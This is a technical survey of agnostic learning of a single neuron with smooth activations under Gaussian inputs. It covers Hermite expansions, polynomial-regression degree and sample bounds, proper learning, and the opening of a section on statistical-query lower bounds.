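# Agnostic learning of a single neuron with a smooth activation under Gaussian inputs: sample and runtime guarantees

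## The learning problem and the mathematics it needs

A single neuron takes an input x of d numbers, forms the weighted sum w·x, and outputs σ(w·x), where w is the vector of weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Neural networks consist of many such units connected together, but statisticians have long used one unit as a model on its own. They usually call it a generalized linear model when they know σ in advance, and a single-index model when they must also estimate σ from the data. With a step function for σ, the neuron is the perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958.

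Learning a neuron means choosing w from labeled examples. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about where the labels come from, and the learner only has to predict nearly as well as the best neuron. The number of examples and the computing time needed depend on the shape of σ and the distribution of the inputs. The sharpest results assume that x follows the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, so its coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

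### The loss, and what the labels may be

The learner sees n pairs (x, y), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The quality of a weight vector is its expected squared error on a fresh pair,

L(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − y)²],

and the benchmark is the best error that any weight vector of length at most W achieves:

OPT = min L(w) over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ W.

*Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way, with Gaussian x, arbitrary y and a known activation.

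The oldest results concern noiseless labels, y = σ(v·x) for some hidden v, where OPT = 0. A weaker assumption allows random noise with mean zero at every x, and OPT is then the noise variance. The agnostic model, which goes back to work by Haussler and by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in the early 1990s, puts no condition on y. The labels might come from a large network, or from a neuron whose outputs an adversary has altered after seeing x. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026), which treats yes-or-no labels, describes OPT as a measure of how noisy the problem is.

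A short calculation shows why arbitrary labels are so much harder than random noise. Let v be the best weight vector, let ξ = y − σ(v·x) be what it fails to explain, and let D(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] be the distance between the neuron w and the best one. Expanding the square gives

L(w) = D(w) − 2E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))·ξ] + OPT.

If ξ averages to zero at every x, the middle term vanishes and L(w) = D(w) + OPT, so getting close to v is equivalent to getting a small loss. In the agnostic case, ξ may correlate with the difference between the two neurons, and the middle term can be as large as 2√(D(w)·OPT). The inequality L(w) ≤ 2D(w) + 2·OPT still holds, but it introduces a factor of 2 on OPT before any algorithm has run. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) use this inequality as the first step of their analysis in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*.

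For bounded inputs and zero-mean noise, Frei and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches OPT + ε with any strictly increasing Lipschitz activation. With arbitrary labels, their guarantee for the same method weakens to a constant multiple of OPT, and for the ReLU, max(0, t), to a multiple of √OPT. Jelena Diakonikolas (2026) gives the geometric reason in *Gradient Alignment, Learning, and Optimization*: arbitrary label noise can create new local minima in an already nonconvex loss and can make the gradient point away from good solutions.

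### What counts as success

The exact agnostic guarantee requires error at most OPT + ε, where ε > 0 is a tolerance chosen by the user. A constant-factor guarantee requires error at most C·OPT + ε, where C is a constant that does not grow with the dimension. Weaker guarantees replace OPT with a power of OPT. For example, *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of order W√OPT + ε for every monotone activation with slope at most 1, even when the learner does not know the activation.

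Suppose a neuron is exactly right on 96% of inputs and off by 1 on the other 4%, and no neuron does better. Then OPT = 0.04. The table gives the leading term of each guarantee at OPT = 0.04 and OPT = 0.0004, with C = 3 and the constants in front of the powers set to 1.

| Guarantee | OPT = 0.04 | OPT = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT + ε | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 3·OPT + ε | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| OPT^(2/3) + ε | 0.117 | 0.0054 |
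| √OPT + ε | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.01, the exact guarantee bounds the error in the first column by 0.05, and the square-root guarantee bounds it by 0.21. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, a learner that ignores x and always answers 1/2 has error at most 0.25, so a bound of 0.21 is only a slight improvement. At OPT = 0.04, the 2/3-power bound happens to match the constant-factor bound. As the data get cleaner and OPT falls, the constant-factor bound falls in proportion, while the 2/3-power and square-root bounds fall more slowly.

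About d/ε² samples suffice if running time is unlimited, but the obvious algorithm, which tries every weight vector on a fine grid, takes time exponential in d. In this literature, "efficient" means polynomial time, where the number of steps is at most polynomial in d and 1/ε. The exact guarantee is computationally hard in this sense even for Gaussian inputs, which is why so much of the work aims for a constant-factor approximation.

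A proper learner must return a weight vector, and hence a neuron, while an improper learner may return any function that predicts well, such as a polynomial in the coordinates of x. Improper learning is never harder, since a neuron is also an allowed answer, so proving that no fast improper learner exists is the stronger result. For arbitrary input distributions, *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) cites NP-hardness results against proper constant-factor learners and results based on cryptographic assumptions against improper ones.

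Papers also differ in their units. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, state errors as root mean square, so that their exact guarantee reads √L ≤ √OPT + ε. Squaring both sides gives L ≤ OPT + 2ε√OPT + ε². With bounded labels OPT is bounded too, because w = 0 already yields a constant prediction, and the excess in squared error is therefore at most a constant times ε. Going the other way takes more care. An excess of ε in squared error is an excess of roughly ε/(2√OPT) in root mean square, which is of order ε when OPT is of constant size but swells to √ε when OPT = 0. So for bounded labels and an OPT that is not tiny, the two conventions for ε agree up to constants. Throughout, ε means excess squared error unless a result is marked otherwise. (The loss that Frei and colleagues use carries an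 extra factor of 1/2, which changes neither C nor the order of ε.)

### Five activations

Most of the results below depend on three properties of the activation σ. It is L-Lipschitz if |σ(s) − σ(t)| ≤ L·|s − t| for all s and t, which for a differentiable function means that its slope is at most L in absolute value. It is monotone if it never decreases. "Smooth" is a looser term that can mean either that σ has several bounded derivatives or that σ is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series around that point.

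| Activation | Formula | Smallest L | Monotone | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 1 | yes | no, kink at 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 1/4 | yes | analytic |
| Softplus | log(1 + e^t) | 1 | yes | analytic |
| erf | (2/√π)·∫₀ᵗ e^(−s²) ds | 2/√π ≈ 1.13 | yes | analytic |
| GELU | t·Φ(t) | about 1.13 | no | analytic |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The Lipschitz constants, except erf's, come from *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), which corrects an older figure of 1 for the sigmoid. The value for erf is its slope at the origin. Luo and colleagues also state Talagrand's contraction lemma, the standard result that brings L into sample counts. By this lemma, passing a class of functions through an L-Lipschitz map multiplies the class's ability to fit random labels by at most L.

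GELU is not monotone, so no theorem that requires monotonicity covers it. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced it as a way to smooth the ReLU, and the two are almost equal far from the origin, but GELU dips to about −0.17 near t = −0.75 before rising back towards 0 on the far left. The step function is monotone, but it jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Some restriction beyond monotonicity is needed in any case, because, as Diakonikolas notes, it is information-theoretically impossible to learn an arbitrary monotone activation to error 1/8, even with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels.

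Smoothness means little without the bound W on the length of the weight vector. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) observes that softplus and GELU each introduce a scale when they round off the kink of the ReLU. A long weight vector makes most inputs to the activation large compared with that scale, so the rounding has little effect. The function softplus(W·t)/W differs from max(0, t) by at most (log 2)/W, which is less than 0.007 at W = 100. Similarly, a sigmoid with a long weight vector is nearly a step function. Zarifis and colleagues note that an L-Lipschitz activation with weights of length W behaves like a WL-Lipschitz activation with weights of length 1. We therefore lose little generality by assuming ‖w‖ = 1 in the calculations below, as long as σ stands for the rescaled activation.

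### Hermite polynomials

If x is Gaussian and w has length 1, the sum t = w·x is a standard Gaussian number, whatever the dimension. Many questions about a neuron in d dimensions become questions about σ on the line, averaged over Gaussian t. The natural coordinates for these averages are the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each degree. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) writes out the first four:

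1, t, (t² − 1)/√2, (t³ − 3t)/√6.

The normalized Hermite polynomials h_j are orthonormal under the standard Gaussian, meaning E[h_j(t)·h_k(t)] equals 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. For example, the mean of h_1(t)·h_3(t) is (E[t⁴] − 3E[t²])/√6 = (3 − 3)/√6 = 0.

Any σ with finite E[σ(t)²] has an expansion σ = Σ c_k·h_k, where the Hermite coefficient c_k = E[σ(t)·h_k(t)] is the coordinate of σ along h_k. Because the h_k are orthonormal, E[σ(t)²] = Σ c_k², as in Pythagoras's theorem. Truncating the expansion after degree K leaves a mean squared error equal to the sum of c_k² over k > K, which is the smallest error any polynomial of degree at most K can achieve.

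*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) computes the coefficients of the ReLU. The first two are c₀ = 1/√(2π) and c₁ = 1/2. All later odd-degree coefficients are zero, and the even-degree ones follow a formula that gives c₂ = 1/(2√π). Stopping at degree 2 produces the parabola 0.199 + 0.5t + 0.199t², whose mean squared distance from the ReLU is 0.011. Adding higher-degree terms reduces this error slowly, because the squares c_k² shrink roughly like k^(−5/2). The ReLU's kink causes this slow decay, whereas for the sigmoid the part of the expansion beyond degree K shrinks exponentially in √K.

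Derivatives make the link between smoothness and coefficients exact. The Hermite polynomials satisfy h_k′ = √k·h_(k−1), so differentiating the expansion term by term gives σ′ = Σ √k·c_k·h_(k−1), and Pythagoras then yields

E[σ′(t)²] = Σ k·c_k².

Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2024) assume a bound on this quantity, among other conditions on σ, in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models*. If σ is L-Lipschitz, the left side is at most L², so high-degree coefficients must be small.

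The error function allows a check by hand. Integrating its squared derivative against the Gaussian gives 4/(√5·π) ≈ 0.569. *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) gives both this value and the full Hermite expansion. In that expansion, the terms k·c_k² at degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7 are 0.424, 0.094, 0.031 and 0.012. They sum to 0.562, and the higher-degree terms make up the difference.

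The same coordinates measure how far apart two neurons are. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) uses the fact that for two standard Gaussians s and t with correlation ρ, E[h_j(s)·h_k(t)] is ρ^k when j = k and 0 otherwise. For unit vectors w and v at angle θ, the sums w·x and v·x have correlation ρ = cos θ, and therefore

E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] = 2·Σ c_k²·(1 − ρ^k).

Since 1 − ρ^k is at most k(1 − ρ) for ρ between 0 and 1, and 2(1 − ρ) = ‖w − v‖², the right side is at most ‖w − v‖²·E[σ′(t)²]. An algorithm that finds nearly the right direction therefore has a small error, provided the activation is not too steep on average. High-degree terms are more sensitive to errors in direction. For example, a term of degree 50 loses most of its correlation at an angle that barely changes the correlation of a term of degree 1.

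### The noise operator

The factors ρ^k turn up again when one blurs σ on purpose. For ρ between 0 and 1, the noise operator T_ρ, also called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck operator, replaces σ by a local average,

T_ρσ(t) = E[σ(ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·z)], with z an independent standard Gaussian.

The mixture ρt + √(1 − ρ²)·z is again a standard Gaussian, so the blurring doesn't change the distribution of the argument. The operator multiplies each Hermite polynomial by a constant, T_ρh_k = ρ^k·h_k, so each coefficient c_k of σ becomes ρ^k·c_k. At ρ = 0.9, the degree-1 coefficient keeps 90% of its size, the degree-10 coefficient 35%, and the degree-50 coefficient about 0.5%.

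The result is smooth even when σ is not. For example, the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin becomes Φ(ρt/√(1 − ρ²)), an S-shaped curve that grows steeper as ρ approaches 1. More generally, Zarifis and colleagues state that if |σ| ≤ B, then T_ρσ has derivatives of every order and is Lipschitz with constant at most B/√(1 − ρ²). A learner can produce this smoothing without changing σ by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs and keeping the labels the same.

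Blurring also introduces error, which the derivative identity lets us bound. The squared distance between σ and T_ρσ is Σ (1 − ρ^k)²·c_k². Each factor (1 − ρ^k)² is at most k(1 − ρ), so the sum is at most (1 − ρ)·E[σ′(t)²]. For erf at ρ = 0.99, this bound is less than 0.006. Zarifis and colleagues prove the same bound with an extra factor of 3, using a different argument.

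## Polynomial regression and how smoothness sets its running time

The standard way to achieve the exact guarantee OPT + ε is to fit a polynomial of degree K in the d coordinates of x, rather than search for a weight vector. K must be large enough that every neuron in the class is close to some polynomial of that degree. A smooth activation σ allows a small K. The running time is d^O(K), so its exponent depends on the smoothness of σ.

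### The low-degree algorithm

Products of one-dimensional Hermite polynomials give a basis in d dimensions. For example, x₁·(x₂² − 1)/√2 is h₁ in the first coordinate times h₂ in the second, and its total degree is 3. Write H_I for such a product, where I lists the degree in each coordinate and |I| is their sum. The H_I are orthonormal under the Gaussian, just as the h_k are on the line. The number of them with total degree at most K is the binomial coefficient

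N = (d + K choose K),

which is at most (d + 1)^K.

Let g(x) = E[y | x] be the average label at x. Among polynomials of degree at most K, the one with the smallest squared error is the part of g's own Hermite expansion up to degree K. Its coefficient along H_I is E[g(x)·H_I(x)], which equals E[y·H_I(x)], and the learner can estimate that average from data. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose the degree K.
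2. For every I with |I| ≤ K, compute a_I, the average of y·H_I(x) over the n samples.
3. Output the polynomial p(x) = Σ a_I·H_I(x).

Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced this low-degree algorithm for Boolean functions, and *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* adapts it to ReLU and sigmoid neurons. Step 2 uses the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input, the restriction that defines correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithms.

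Ordinary least squares is an alternative to steps 2 and 3. The learner treats the N basis polynomials as features and picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of (p(x) − y)² over the sample. Least squares does not require knowing the input distribution, whereas averaging requires that distribution's orthonormal polynomials. Bizeul and Klartag (2025), in *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, analyze both averaging and least squares for noisy observations of a Lipschitz function. To keep the fit stable, they set the degree to ⌊log n / log d⌋ − 4, which leaves at least about d⁴ samples per coefficient. They then prove the same error bound for both methods, for n from d⁵ up to a limit that grows faster than any fixed power of d. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) shows that polynomial regression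 also works for one-layer networks with smooth activations under some non-Gaussian inputs.

### Why the polynomial competes with the best neuron

The fitted polynomial has two sources of error: the neuron is not exactly a polynomial, and the coefficients come from a finite sample.

Let v be the best weight vector, scaled to length 1 as before, and write s(x) = σ(v·x). Let δ be the root-mean-square distance between s and its best approximation of degree K. Rotating the coordinates so that v points along the first axis changes neither the Gaussian distribution nor the degree of any polynomial. The distance in d dimensions is therefore the same as on the line:

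δ² = Σ c_k² over k > K.

Assume that the labels satisfy |y| ≤ B, and write ‖f‖² for E[f(x)²]. The error of any predictor f splits as L(f) = E[(y − g)²] + ‖f − g‖², and the first term is the same for every f. Now split g and s into their parts of degree at most K, called g_low and s_low, and the remainders g_high and s_high. The best polynomial is p* = g_low, and

L(p*) − OPT = ‖g_high‖² − ‖g_low − s_low‖² − ‖g_high − s_high‖².

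Dropping the middle term and expanding the last one gives

L(p*) − OPT ≤ 2·E[g_high·s_high] − δ² ≤ 2Bδ.

The final step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with ‖g_high‖ ≤ ‖g‖ ≤ B and ‖s_high‖ = δ.

This calculation shows that agnostic learning can require a closer polynomial approximation than learning with mean-zero noise. If the noise averages to zero at every x, then g = s and the excess error is exactly δ², so a distance of δ = √ε is enough. With arbitrary labels, the high-degree part of g may correlate with the high-degree part of the neuron. The excess error can then be of order δ, so the learner needs δ to be about ε. This doubles the exponent in the degree formulas below, which are powers of 1/ε for most activations.

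For the sampling error, each a_I is an unbiased estimate with variance at most E[y²·H_I(x)²]/n ≤ B²/n. By orthonormality, the expected value of ‖p − p*‖² is the sum of the N variances. Since p* is the best polynomial, L(p) = L(p*) + ‖p − p*‖², so altogether

E[L(p)] ≤ OPT + 2Bδ + N·B²/n.

About N·B²/ε samples therefore suffice, and computing N averages over n samples takes about N·n steps. Both counts are d^O(K) for fixed ε and B. To get a bound that holds with high probability rather than on average, the learner can repeat the procedure on fresh data, clip each polynomial to [−B, B] (which never increases its error), and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out samples.

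Bizeul and Klartag's bound for the averaging version has the same two parts. For a 1-Lipschitz target and Gaussian noise of variance τ², they bound the expected squared distance to the target by 1/K + (C·K + 4τ²)·N/n, where C is an absolute constant. The sampling term has an additional factor K because Lipschitz functions can be unbounded. They subtract the average label first because a large constant offset would otherwise inflate the variance of every coefficient.

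*Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* gives a larger sample count, about d^K/ε⁴, because it measures success by correlation, requiring E[p(x)·y] to be within ε of the best neuron's. Scaling up a predictor raises its correlation, so the learner has to rescale the fitted polynomial to a fixed norm. When the polynomial's norm is small, this rescaling magnifies the errors in its coefficients.

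None of these bounds uses the fact that a neuron depends on a single direction. For a unit vector w,

h_k(w·x) = Σ √(k!/I!)·w^I·H_I(x), summed over all I with |I| = k,

where I! is the product of the factorials of the entries of I, and w^I is the product of the coordinates of w raised to those entries. Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019), in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*, use this expansion for a w with equal weights. Once σ is known, the d coordinates of w determine all N coefficients of the neuron, but the regression estimates each coefficient separately.

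To learn a single neuron, polynomial regression uses far more samples than the roughly d/ε² that suffice when computing time is unlimited, but it competes with a much larger class of functions. Bizeul and Klartag show that for the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions of d variables, the best squared error achievable from n samples is of order log d / log n over a wide range of n, even with no limit on computation. An error of ε therefore requires d^Θ(1/ε) samples. Polynomial regression matches that rate, so it is close to optimal for arbitrary Lipschitz functions.

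### From derivatives to degrees

What remains is to find how large K must be for δ ≤ ε. If σ is L-Lipschitz, the derivative identity gives Σ k·c_k² = E[σ′(t)²] ≤ L². Every term beyond degree K carries a factor k of at least K + 1, so

δ² ≤ L²/(K + 1),

and K = (L/ε)² is enough. Bizeul and Klartag state the same inequality for functions of d variables, with the squared length of the gradient in place of σ′(t)².

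A fast oscillation shows that this bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor for Lipschitz activations in general. The function sin(ωt)/ω is 1-Lipschitz, and its squared Hermite coefficients are

c_k² = (1/ω²)·e^(−ω²)·ω^(2k)/k! for odd k, and 0 for even k.

Apart from the factor 1/ω², these are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean ω², so most of the function's weight is at degrees near ω². With ω = 5, no polynomial of degree below 25 approximates the function to within 0.1. The general bound for L = 1 and ε = 0.1 is degree 100.

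More derivatives bring the degree down. The identity for the s-th derivative is

Σ k(k − 1)···(k − s + 1)·c_k² = E[σ^(s)(t)²], summed over k ≥ s,

which Dick, Irrgeher and colleagues (2016), in *On the optimal order of integration in Hermite spaces with finite smoothness*, use to measure smoothness in a problem of numerical integration. Suppose that the right side is at most M². For k > K, the product k(k − 1)···(k − s + 1) is at least (K + 2 − s)^s, and therefore

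δ ≤ M/(K + 2 − s)^(s/2).

Solving for the degree gives K = (M/ε)^(2/s) + s − 2, or (M/ε)^(2/s) to leading order when ε is small. For M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the degree is 9,999 with one derivative, 100 with two, and 12 with four.

The ReLU has only one derivative with a finite mean square, because its slope jumps at 0, so the formula with s = 1 gives a degree of order 1/ε². Using the explicit coefficients gives a smaller degree. Since c_k² falls like k^(−5/2) at even degrees, the sum beyond K falls like K^(−3/2), so δ falls like K^(−3/4) and K = Θ(ε^(−4/3)). The derivative formula would give the same degree for s = 3/2. Diakonikolas and colleagues confirm the exponent 4/3 with a theorem of Ganzburg on polynomial approximation, and they prove that CSQ algorithms cannot avoid the resulting d^Ω(K) complexity.

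### Analytic activations

The sigmoid has derivatives of every order, so we can choose any s. A larger s shrinks the power of 1/ε, but the derivatives grow. As a function of a complex variable, 1/(1 + e^(−t)) has its singularities nearest the real line at t = ±iπ, where the denominator is zero, so it is analytic and bounded on every disc of radius 3 centered on the real line. Cauchy's estimate, which bounds the derivatives of an analytic function, then gives |σ^(s)(t)| ≤ C·s!/3^s for some constant C.

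If s is about ln(1/ε), then (1/ε)^(2/s) is about e², and (s!/3^s)^(2/s) is roughly (s/(3e))² by Stirling's formula. Their product is about s²/9, so a degree of order log²(1/ε) is enough.

The Hermite coefficients give the same degree. The sigmoid's odd-degree coefficients are exp(−Θ(√k)), and its even-degree coefficients are zero except at k = 0. The sum of the squared coefficients beyond degree K is then about √K·exp(−Θ(√K)), which falls to ε² when √K is of order log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to show that the required degree is Θ(log²(1/ε)).

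The error function needs even less, because it is a blurred step. Applying the noise operator T_ρ to the sign function, which is −1 for negative t and 1 for positive t, gives

T_ρ sign(t) = 2Φ(ρt/√(1 − ρ²)) − 1 = erf(ρt/√(2(1 − ρ²))).

At ρ² = 2/3 the argument on the right is just t, so erf is the sign function blurred at ρ ≈ 0.816. The noise operator multiplies the degree-k coefficient by ρ^k, and the squared coefficients of sign add up to 1. Hence

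δ² ≤ ρ^(2(K + 1)),

and it is enough that K + 1 ≥ ln(1/ε)/ln(1/ρ). For a fixed ρ this is O(log(1/ε)), without the square.

The sign function's coefficients, as listed by Goel and colleagues, provide a check. The squared coefficient at degree 1 is 2/π, and multiplying it by 2/3 gives 0.424. At degree 3 it is 1/(3π), and multiplying it by (2/3)³ gives 0.0314, three times which is 0.094. The values 0.424 and 0.094 agree with the erf terms in the previous section's derivative check.

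The same argument covers any activation of the form T_ρf with f square-integrable, because the tail of its expansion shrinks at least as fast as ρ^(K + 1). The sigmoid is not of this form for any ρ < 1, because it has singularities at ±iπ and Gaussian smoothing removes every singularity in the complex plane. Both functions are S-shaped and infinitely differentiable, so the difference in degree comes entirely from their behavior away from the real line.

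### The degrees in numbers

The table uses hidden constants of 1, δ = ε and weight vectors of length 1. Its last two columns give the smallest degree that achieves δ ≤ ε, found by summing the squared coefficients.

| Activation | Formula for K | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | True degree, ε = 0.1 | True degree, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any 1-Lipschitz | (1/ε)² | 100 | 10,000 | depends on σ | depends on σ |
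| ReLU | ε^(−4/3) | 22 | 464 | 4 | about 56 |
| Sigmoid | ln²(1/ε) | 5 | 21 | 1 | 3 |
| erf | ln(1/ε) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

The formulas describe how the degree grows as ε shrinks, but at these accuracies the constants matter just as much. A sigmoid with a unit weight vector is so nearly linear that the line 0.5 + 0.207t approximates it to within 0.03 in root mean square. The error function is about 4.5 times as steep at the origin, so it needs a higher degree at both accuracies, even though its degree grows more slowly as ε approaches zero. For the ReLU, the formula overstates the degree by a factor of five to eight.

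Even at small degrees, polynomial regression needs a lot of computation and data in high dimension. At d = 100, a polynomial of degree 3 has 176,851 coefficients, one of degree 4 has 4,598,126, and one of degree 5 has 96,560,646. With labels between −1 and 1, reducing the sampling term N·B²/n to 0.1 at degree 5 takes nearly a billion labeled examples. At the same accuracy, d/ε² is 10,000. A ReLU at ε = 0.01 needs a degree of about 56, which gives the polynomial around 10⁴³ coefficients.

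For fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in d. When ε shrinks as d grows, for example as 1/d, the regression needs a higher degree and the running time becomes superpolynomial. It is d^O(log² d) for the sigmoid and exponential in a power of d for the ReLU.

### Longer weight vectors

All these degrees assume ‖w‖ = 1. For a weight vector of length W, the rescaled activation is σ(Wt), and its s-th derivative is W^s times as large. If M bounds |σ^(s)| everywhere, the degree formula becomes

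K ≈ (W^s·M/ε)^(2/s) = W²·(M/ε)^(2/s).

The factor is W² for every s, and for s = 1 it turns (L/ε)² into (WL/ε)². More derivatives improve the dependence on ε but not on W. Rescaling the sigmoid moves its singularities to ±iπ/W, so the discs on which it is analytic shrink by a factor of W, and its degree bound also grows by a factor of W², to order W²·log²(1/ε).

For erf(Wt) the blurring argument gives the constant as well. This function is the sign function blurred at ρ² = 2W²/(1 + 2W²), which approaches 1 as W grows, and solving for the degree gives

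K ≈ 4W²·ln(1/ε) for large W.

At W = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 920. It is loose because it treats all the squared coefficients of sign as if they belonged to degrees just above K. Summing the actual squared coefficients gives a degree of just over 100, compared with 3 at W = 1. With d = 100, increasing the length of the weight vector from 1 to 10 therefore raises the number of polynomial coefficients from 176,851 to around 10⁶⁰.

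For erf, the degree eventually stops growing with W, because erf(Wt) approaches the sign function. The squared coefficients of sign fall like k^(−3/2), so its δ falls like K^(−1/4), and a degree of order 1/ε⁴ suffices however long the weight vector is. For the ReLU, max(0, Wt) = W·max(0, t), so a longer weight vector only multiplies the function by a constant, and the degree grows like (W/ε)^(4/3).

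A claim that sigmoids are easier than ReLUs therefore depends on W. If W is constant, the sigmoid's log²(1/ε) is far below the ReLU's ε^(−4/3) for small ε. If W grows like 1/ε, the sigmoid's bound becomes ε^(−2)·log²(1/ε). This exceeds the ReLU's bound at W = 1 and is close to the ReLU's bound at the same W, ε^(−8/3).

### Returning a neuron

The regression outputs a polynomial in d variables, which is almost never a neuron. The algorithm fits everything in g up to degree K, including structure that no neuron has. If y = x₁x₂, for instance, the population fit at degree 2 is x₁x₂ itself, with zero error, although no function of a single weighted sum equals this product. The exact guarantee permits such an output, and the polynomial is good enough for prediction. It is less useful to someone who wants the weight vector or a model that takes d numbers to store.

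However, the fitted polynomial contains enough information to find a good neuron. For a unit vector w, the error of σ(w·x) is E[y²] − 2E[y·σ(w·x)] + E[σ(t)²], and only the middle term depends on w. Replacing y with p* changes the correlation E[y·σ(w·x)] by at most Bδ, so the learner can look for the w whose neuron correlates best with the polynomial.

Only a few directions matter, so the algorithm can avoid searching over all of them, which would take time exponential in d. Let G be the d × d matrix E[∇p*(x)·∇p*(x)ᵀ], which measures how strongly p* varies along each direction. By the derivative identity, its eigenvalues add up to at most K·B², so at most K·B²/η of them exceed a threshold η. Let U be the space spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors. Along any unit vector orthogonal to U, the mean squared slope of p* is at most η. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds a function's variance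 by its mean squared slope, so the part of w orthogonal to U has little effect on the correlation with p*. Replacing that part with any other vector of the same length orthogonal to U changes the correlation by at most 2√η·‖σ‖, where ‖σ‖² = E[σ(t)²].

A learner therefore only has to try a fine grid of vectors inside U, completing each one with an arbitrary orthogonal part. If the labels and ‖σ‖ are bounded by constants, taking η of order ε² gives U a dimension of order K/ε². For a Lipschitz activation, the grid then has about (L/ε)^O(K/ε²) points. Combining this search with the regression gives a proper learner with error OPT + ε. Its running time is polynomial in d for each fixed ε, but its dependence on 1/ε is much worse than that of polynomial regression alone.

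Goel and colleagues show that a proper learner for the ReLU cannot be fast in both d and 1/ε, assuming that the well-studied problem of learning sparse parities with noise is hard. In that problem, each input is a random string of d signs. The label is the product of k of these signs, at hidden positions, and is flipped with some fixed probability. The best known algorithm for finding the hidden positions takes about d^(0.8k) time.

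The reduction makes the inputs Gaussian by multiplying each sign by the absolute value of an independent Gaussian, and it recodes the labels as 0 and 1. A ReLU with equal weights on the k hidden positions then has a correlation of at least 2^(−O(k)) with the parity. To test a position, the reduction deletes that coordinate and runs the ReLU learner on the rest. If the position was hidden, the labels are now random and independent of the remaining inputs, and no ReLU has an error below 1/2 − 1/(4π) ≈ 0.42. Otherwise, some ReLU has a slightly lower error. Detecting the difference requires accuracy ε = 2^(−O(k)), so k can be of order log(1/ε), and a ReLU learner must take time d^Ω(log(1/ε)) if the parity problem takes d^Ω(k).

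This argument requires the learner to output a ReLU. An improper learner could predict 1/2 for every input, with an error of 0.25. This prediction satisfies the guarantee whether or not the labels are coin flips, and it reveals nothing about the hidden positions. Ruling out fast improper learners requires different constructions.

"Proper" can also mean something weaker than returning a neuron. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, give a learner that always returns a function that is λ-Lipschitz on all of d-dimensional space. Its error, absolute or squared, is within ε of the best λ-Lipschitz function's, and it uses (d + 1)^poly(Vλ/ε) samples and time, where V² ≥ 1 is a known bound on the variance of the labels. They also show that some known bound on the scale of the labels is necessary. Every neuron with WL ≤ λ is λ-Lipschitz, so the learner's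 error is also at most OPT + ε for such neurons, although the function it returns is not a neuron.

Ordinary polynomial regression does not have this property, because a polynomial can be accurate on average and still be very steep in regions that Gaussian samples rarely reach. Lange and colleagues fix this in several stages, described here for λ = 1. They first fit the polynomial while limiting the mean square of the amount by which its gradient's length exceeds 1. This constraint is convex in the coefficients, so standard optimization can handle it. They then apply Gaussian smoothing and clipping to get a function q that agrees with a Lipschitz function on almost all inputs.

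The next stage removes the exceptions. To correct the value at x, the algorithm evaluates q at random points near x and scores every threshold a. The score is a if at least half of the nearby values are at most a. Otherwise, it is a plus a penalty that grows as the fraction of values at most a shrinks. The corrected value is the lowest score. With exact probabilities, this correction would be 1-Lipschitz everywhere. The algorithm estimates them by sampling, so the correction is only approximately 1-Lipschitz, and a final round of smoothing and rescaling restores the exact bound.

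The correction scales well with d but poorly with 1/ε. It works only if the excess slope of the fitted polynomial is at most exp(−Ω(1/ε⁴)). For labels bounded by a constant, their bounds then give a degree of roughly 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε² for regression without the constraint. The constraint controls the predictor at every input, which matters when a later step relies on small changes in x causing only small changes in the output, as in private data release or defenses against adversarial perturbations.

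## Why matching the best neuron takes more than polynomial time

Polynomial regression reaches the exact guarantee in time d^O(K), and the degree K grows as ε shrinks. A much faster algorithm would have to find the direction of the best neuron without estimating every coefficient up to degree K. Lower bounds rule out such an algorithm within large families and, under assumptions from cryptography and learning theory, in general. The proofs all use examples where the labels look like noise to any efficient test, but a single neuron predicts them very slightly better than a constant does.

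### Statistical queries and sample size

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s. An SQ algorithm gets information about the data through queries instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and it receives some number within τ of E[q(x, y)], possibly the least helpful one. A correlational (CSQ) algorithm can only query averages of the form E[h(x)·y], where h has mean square at most 1. It can compute averages of functions of x alone without queries, because the input distribution is known.

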